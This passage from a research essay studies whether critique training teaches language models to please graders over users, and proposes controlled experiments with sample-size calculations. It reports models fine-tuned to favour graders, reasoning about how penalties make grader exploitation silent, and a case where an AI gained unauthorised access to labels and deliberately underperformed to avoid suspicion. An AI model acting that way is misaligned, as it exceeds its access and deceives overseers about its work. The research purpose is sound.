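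The researchers made three further versions of gpt-oss-120b, each meant to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They put the model in workspaces where these parties' preferences conflicted and told it to serve one of them. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on the edited runs. On short Python tasks, each version favoured its own target. The grader-pleasing version sided with the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

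The user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tests when the grader and users disagreed. Højmark and colleagues blame its training rather than the measurement. When they asked the models directly whom they served, the user-pleasing version named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing one named the grader 99% of the time. The original model had leaned towards the grader on all four sets, and training it to please users moved it towards users on every one.

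This result shows that pleasing a user and pleasing a grader can be told apart, which matters for critique training because a critic usually speaks from the user's side of the conversation. In the DeepMind example, the student called its teacher "the user". A model that learned to flatter its critics might therefore behave like the user-pleasing version, and its grader gap against users could shrink. Sycophancy towards a critic is not in itself evidence of reward-seeking, but it doesn't rule it out either, because a model can become much more eager to please users and still side with the grader when the two conflict. An auditor should compare the gap with that of the starting checkpoint, not with zero.

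The three versions learned their aims from a fairly small set of examples. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that this probably taught them surface patterns, so aims that develop over a long RL run may be harder to separate.

### Objections

Some readers object to treating thoughts about graders as a special kind of behaviour. They argue that any capable model has to work out where its input came from and what the writer wanted, and that a task often leaves it unclear whether the writer meant grading to be part of the problem. They see metagaming as ordinary inference that researchers happen to dislike. One author replied that the concept does need a better definition, but that some cases are clear, such as a model that worries about a monitor when its task mentions none. The author added that such reasoning is not harmful in itself.

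The objection is strongest against counting how often a model mentions graders. It is weaker against the grader gap, which measures whether the model follows the grader's preferences or the user's when it has learned that they conflict. A model that only inferred what the user meant would have no reason to write comprehensions after learning that users prefer loops.

Another suggestion is that the idea of a grader comes from pretraining, which includes plenty of text about exams, unit tests and reward functions, and that RL only strengthens it wherever it helps. The method relies on a similar assumption, since Højmark and colleagues chose the user, the grader and the developer because they expect any capable model to already have a concept of each. Pretraining could explain why the early checkpoint had a grader gap, but it can't by itself explain why the gap later grew, because all four checkpoints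 share the same pretraining. The study measured only behaviour and written reasoning, so what RL changed inside the model remains unknown.

A further criticism is that many habits left by RL are reflexes. A model may keep using a stock phrase that a judge once liked, even after the user explains why it is annoying. Such a reflex doesn't depend on what the model now believes about the grader, so it would produce no gap. This is consistent with the definition of reward-seeking, but it limits what an auditor can conclude from the absence of a gap. The students in Yue and Vance's experiments took on their judges' blind spots but might still have shown a grader gap of zero.

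The method also depends on the model believing the documents. The researchers scanned about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt and found one, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether the grader's preference was a red herring. This scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. One author expects that more capable models may recognise that such documents are false, and thinks developers could probably train today's models to do so.

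### Using the method on a critique-trained model

Testing a critique-trained model would require new documents that treat the critic and the grader as separate authorities. For the DeepMind training, one set of documents could describe teachers who like short solutions and an automatic check that favours long ones, and the other set could describe the reverse. The wording would have to match how the model represents its situation, because documents about "teachers" may not affect how it treats critiques if it represents the teacher as a user. Documents that pair the critic with ordinary users would help show whether the model distinguishes between the two.

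The test tasks should include critiques, because a gap measured on plain programming tasks may not hold in a tutoring conversation. The style should be one the model uses only some of the time. In one test, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote a certain kind of error handling, and its results were too uncertain to be much use.

An auditor should also check that each copy remembers what both authorities want. The leadership-pleasing model correctly recalled EU law's preference every time after training on documents about the law alone, but only 27% of the time after training on documents about the law and OpenAI's leadership together. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the fact but that its loyalty to the leadership interfered with recall. Critique training could therefore widen a gap by making a critic's wishes easier to remember, without making the model more willing to follow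 them.

The honesty experiment could be adapted to test capitulation. One copy of the model would learn from documents that the grader rewards changing an answer after any objection, while users want correct answers kept. The other copy would learn that these preferences are swapped. Both would then face empty objections to answers they had got right. If the first copy changed its answers much more often, its capitulation would depend on its beliefs about the grader. If both changed their answers equally often, a fixed habit would be the likelier explanation, provided that both had learned and recalled the documents.

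That condition is hard to verify. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean a poor set-up. An auditor could guard against this by also testing a model trained to please critics, which ought to show a gap in the critic's favour. The method requires fine-tuning the model, so outside auditors could use it on open models but would need the developer's help with most others. Auditors would also need to test the comparison copy trained without critiques, because o3's gap grew without any reported critique training.

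Even a reliable grader gap wouldn't show what training taught the model about a real judge, because the method gives the model an invented belief and measures whether the model acts on it. To find that out, a researcher would also have to ask the model to predict a real judge's choices.

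## An experiment that would isolate the effect of critique training

In the closest existing study, *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), Zeng, Das and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to anticipate a simulated user it worked with on mathematics, programming and writing. The model drafts an answer, writes the reply it expects, revises until it expects the user to be satisfied, and only then shows the user the draft. RL rewards task success, minus a small penalty for the user's effort. The full method also trains the model to predict the user's actual replies. One comparison model skipped only this direct training in prediction, so it still practised with feedback.

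The table shows how far the words of the predicted and actual replies overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Before training | RL with feedback | RL with feedback and prediction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.8 | 14.0 | 19.7 |
| Programming | 13.8 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| Writing | 10.4 | 15.8 | 35.8 |

RL with feedback taught the model little about what the user would say, even though it used its own predictions to decide when to revise. When GPT-4o mini scored how well each prediction anticipated the substance of the reply, the model without prediction training scored 30 to 33 and the full method scored 42 to 47, so the gap wasn't only in wording.

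This is the most direct evidence so far that practising with feedback doesn't automatically teach a model to predict its critic, but it comes from one training run per method and one simulated user. The reward came from answer keys, unit tests and overlap with a reference document, so the model got no reward for the user's approval alone. Zeng and colleagues didn't report whether the model could predict a different user, or whether it dropped right answers under pressure. Their plain RL model can't serve as a control because it made no predictions. No one seems to have run the full experiment yet, so the design below is a proposal.

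### Five versions of one model

All five versions start from the same checkpoint. Four of them then train on the same problems, which have checkable answers, with equal compute.

| Version | Training | Compare it with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | | |
| Single-turn RL | One attempt at each problem | Untrained | RL on these problems |
| Truthful critics | Attempts, accurate critiques and retries | Single-turn RL | Critiques, together with practice at retrying |
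| Critique prediction | The same, plus predicting the critic's words | Truthful critics | Learning to predict critiques |
| Mixed critics | Critics that are sometimes wrong, and a reward for good transitions | Truthful critics | Practice at rejecting bad critiques |

The comparison between truthful critics and single-turn RL matters most. A sixth version could retry after being told only that its answer was wrong, in a message like the one Song and colleagues used. This would separate the effect of critiques from the effect of practice at retrying.

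The mixed-critics version also changes two things, the critics and the reward. If it does better, a further run with mixed critics and an ordinary final-answer reward would show whether the transition reward was necessary. Mixed critics must sometimes object to right answers, so their conversations have to continue after the model gives one. The truthful critics' conversations should continue too, with the critic confirming the right answer, so that both versions get practice at keeping an answer.

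Equal compute should mean equal numbers of generated tokens and training updates. Zeng and colleagues gave their plain-RL model the same token allowance per round as their full method, but its programming and writing conversations ended after the first draft, so it got much less practice.

### What to measure

The auditor runs the four-transition test on each model with valid critiques, with misleading critiques and with no critique. Adding critiques of a mistake the model didn't make also helps. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) compares how often simulated students switch to the right answer after different kinds of feedback. If the rates are about equal, the students are reacting to being corrected rather than to what the correction says.

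The critiques should all have the same tone and level of detail. Yao and colleagues cite Kim and Khashabi, who found that casual feedback sways models more than formal critiques do, and that detailed reasoning sways them even when its conclusion is wrong.

The auditor should report capitulation as a share of right answers, because a more accurate model has more of them to lose. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told chemistry models that their answers were wrong whether or not they were. This lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points at the first stage of training and by 8.7 to 9.2 after preference optimisation. Accuracy after a neutral review had risen from 28.0% to 41.1%, so the loss grew from about 12% of that accuracy to about 22%, which is still a large increase but proportionally smaller than the one in points.

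How consistently a model gives an answer also affects how often pushback changes it. Huang and Zhang had frontier models judge each of their moral stories 21 times. An opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on stories where those judgements were clearly split than on stories where they all agreed. The auditor should therefore sample answers to each question several times and compare models on questions they answer equally consistently. The auditor should also leave out answers that are right only by luck, because when Huang and Zhang put a model's less frequent verdict in the transcript, most models went back to their usual one almost regardless of what the user said.

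**Predicting critics.** The auditor shows the model a problem and an answer, and asks what a particular critic will say. One critic took part in training and the other is unfamiliar. A model that has become better at finding errors should predict both critics better, while knowledge of the training critic should help only with that one. A simple measure of this knowledge is

K = (known − unfamiliar) after critique training − (known − unfamiliar) after single-turn RL.

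Suppose the single-turn model predicts each critic correctly 50% of the time, and the critique-trained model predicts the known critic correctly 62% of the time and the unfamiliar one 57%. K is then 5 points, and the other 7 points of improvement on the known critic come from general skill. Some questions should ask which of two equally correct answers the critic would prefer, because finding errors doesn't help answer them.

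*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses a similar control. It tests whether a model predicts a person's judgements better when given examples of that person's judgements than when given examples of someone else's. Without examples, the models predicted people's choices correctly 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so they could still improve a lot by learning about a particular evaluator.

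In training, one named critic could prefer short solutions and another long ones, while an automatic check ignores length. The auditor then attaches each name to the same critique. If the length of the revision changes with the name, the model is using what it learned about the critic. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests a control. Its models judged users' sums after reading a label that described how strongly the evaluator rewarded agreement, and one comparison model was trained with shuffled labels. Similarly, training a model with the critics' names shuffled would show how much revisions vary with a name that carries no information. The untrained and single-turn models were not trained with these critics, so the auditor should also test all five versions with a one-sentence description of each critic's preference.

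Measuring the grader gap requires two fine-tuned copies of each version. In Højmark and colleagues' study, each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of invented documents. With the same amount of data per copy, testing one coding style and one pair of authorities would require ten copies and about 200 million tokens in total.

**Recognising tests.** The auditor compares signs of suspecting a test after corrections in the training critic's style and in an ordinary user's.

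### What each explanation predicts

Most entries compare the truthful-critics model with the single-turn RL model. The last column adds the possibility that critique training teaches only a habit of yielding to critiques.

| Measurement | It learns about its evaluators | It learns only to find errors | RL of any kind is responsible | It learns a habit of giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after a valid critique | More | More | No difference | More, and also after critiques of the wrong mistake |
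| Right answers dropped after a misleading critique | More, if giving way suits that critic | No more, perhaps fewer | No difference | More, whoever the critic is |
| Predicting critics | Better, most of all for the known critic | Equally better for both | No difference | No change |
| Revisions when tastes are swapped | Change more | No change | No difference | No change |
| Grader gap | Wider, if the model uses its knowledge to earn reward | No change | Wider than in the untrained model, but equal in both | No change |
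| Signs of suspecting a test | More, especially in the training critic's style | No change | More than in the untrained model, but equal in both | No change |

If earlier training explains everything, the untrained model will already show the behaviour and the other versions won't differ from it. A mixed result is more likely. For example, a model might predict its known critic unusually well but write the same revision whatever that critic likes, which would mean it had learned about an evaluator without using that knowledge. The two rows on critics and tastes are therefore the most informative, because capitulation can rise for several reasons.

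### How many answers and training runs

Suppose the single-turn model drops 10% of its right answers after misleading critiques, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15% in the truthful-critics model. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 · 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 682

initially correct answers, where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.15. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 the chance of missing a real rise. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so 690 is a sensible target. A model that gets 60% of questions right would need 1,150 questions to supply them.

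The number of right answers needed depends on what share of them the model drops before any extra training. For the four open models that Ma and colleagues studied, that share ranged from 17% to 74% on average. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% requires about 1,560 right answers. Testing all four comparisons in the first design table calls for a stricter threshold, which raises the original 690 to about 970.

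These figures treat each version as a single fixed model, but two runs of the same training can turn out differently. Let σ be the standard deviation of the capitulation rate between runs, r the number of runs per version, and m the number of right answers tested in each run. The variance of the measured difference is then

2σ²/r + 0.2175/(r · m),

and it must not exceed 0.0025/7.84, or about 0.00032.

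| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version | Right answers needed in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 | 690 |
| 2 points | 4 | 460 |
| 3 points | 5 | No number is enough |
| 3 points | 6 | 1,920 |
| 3 points | 8 | 290 |

With a standard deviation of 3 points and one run per version, two identical training recipes would differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. Adding more questions wouldn't prevent this. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when there are so few, so a careful team would add one or two.

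Nobody seems to have measured this variation for capitulation after critique training. Yue and Vance's repeat runs sometimes differed widely, so a pilot study should come first. If money is short, most of the runs should go to the single-turn RL and truthful-critic conditions, since comparing them most directly tests whether critiques have any effect.

### Choices for someone who must train now

Mixed critics are a better choice than truthful ones for a model that gives way easily. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that training on critiques may teach models to follow them indiscriminately, and a model trained only with a truthful critic never has a reason to reject a critique. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced training improved both resistance and acceptance.

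Mixed training requires someone to write convincing bad critiques and know which ones are bad. It can also harm a model that already tends to keep its right answers. Qwen3 8B dropped only 17% of its right answers before Ma and colleagues trained it, and training on both pressure and evidence made it capitulate more on three of four datasets. Developers should therefore measure how often a model capitulates before they train it this way.

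The transition reward also needs careful tuning. Xu and colleagues found that a small penalty for staying wrong raised repairs from 3.48% to 5.09% of questions, but quadrupling the penalty sharply reduced repairs and increased capitulation.

Rewards based on checkable outcomes are safer than judged rewards wherever they are available, because pleasing the critic doesn't increase them unless it also improves the answer. Judged rewards can favour agreement, as Shapira and colleagues showed for preference training. However, relying on checkable outcomes narrows the range of tasks, and answer keys can also contain mistakes.

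Some tasks can only be graded by a judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that feedback from a flawed verifier can't by itself reduce exploits without also losing right answers. Audits that reveal whether accepted answers are correct can do better if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the flawed reward, though it can still suppress some right answers. A developer who can have humans check only some answers should focus much of that checking on answers the judge accepted, and should use different models as critic and judge.

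Training with several critics gives a model less reason to learn any one critic's habits, although panels of judges still share many doubts and blind spots. The evidence for using several critics is indirect, and they cost more to run. If some are more reliable than others, the model also needs a way to tell which to trust. Showing the model each critic's past accuracy, but not its name, would give it that information and make the critic's identity less useful, though this also remains to be tested.

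Training a model to predict critiques is worth trying when an automatic check sets the reward. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, adding critique prediction raised scores from 77.8% to 79.6% in mathematics and from 47.0% to 51.1% in programming, though both gains are small compared with their margins of error. Song and colleagues found that it beat self-distillation on most puzzles and mathematics tests. For example, training on one set of mathematics problems led to a MATH500 score of 63.6% with critique prediction and 59.8% with self-distillation.

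In creative writing, where a judge set the reward, prediction did worse than self-distillation on both benchmarks (8.40 against 8.80, and 6.39 against 6.71). The main drawback of prediction is that it produces a model that can anticipate its critic's reactions, and the incentive to use that ability is strongest when a judge sets the reward. Current evidence therefore favours leaving prediction out in that case.

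A developer who penalises a model for reasoning about its grader can penalise only the reasoning it writes down. Suppose that exploiting knowledge of the grader adds g to the score, writing about the grader incurs a penalty of c, and exploiting the knowledge without writing about it loses h through lower accuracy. Compared with a model that ignores the grader, one that exploits it openly gains g − c and one that exploits it silently gains g − h. A large c removes the gain from open exploitation, but silent exploitation still raises the score whenever g is larger than h. The penalty might prevent inferences that take many written steps, but it is more likely to hide easy ones, such as a guess that the grader likes long answers.

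Anthropic's models have already shown awareness of graders without putting it into words, so h is probably small for some inferences. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising the behaviour itself may change only the model's beliefs about the grader. They also cite earlier work in which safety training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

A penalty also destroys evidence. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Without that statement, the result might have passed for an honest, imperfect attempt. It is safer to reduce g by correcting the grader's errors, and to keep the written reasoning out of the reward so that auditors can still use it.
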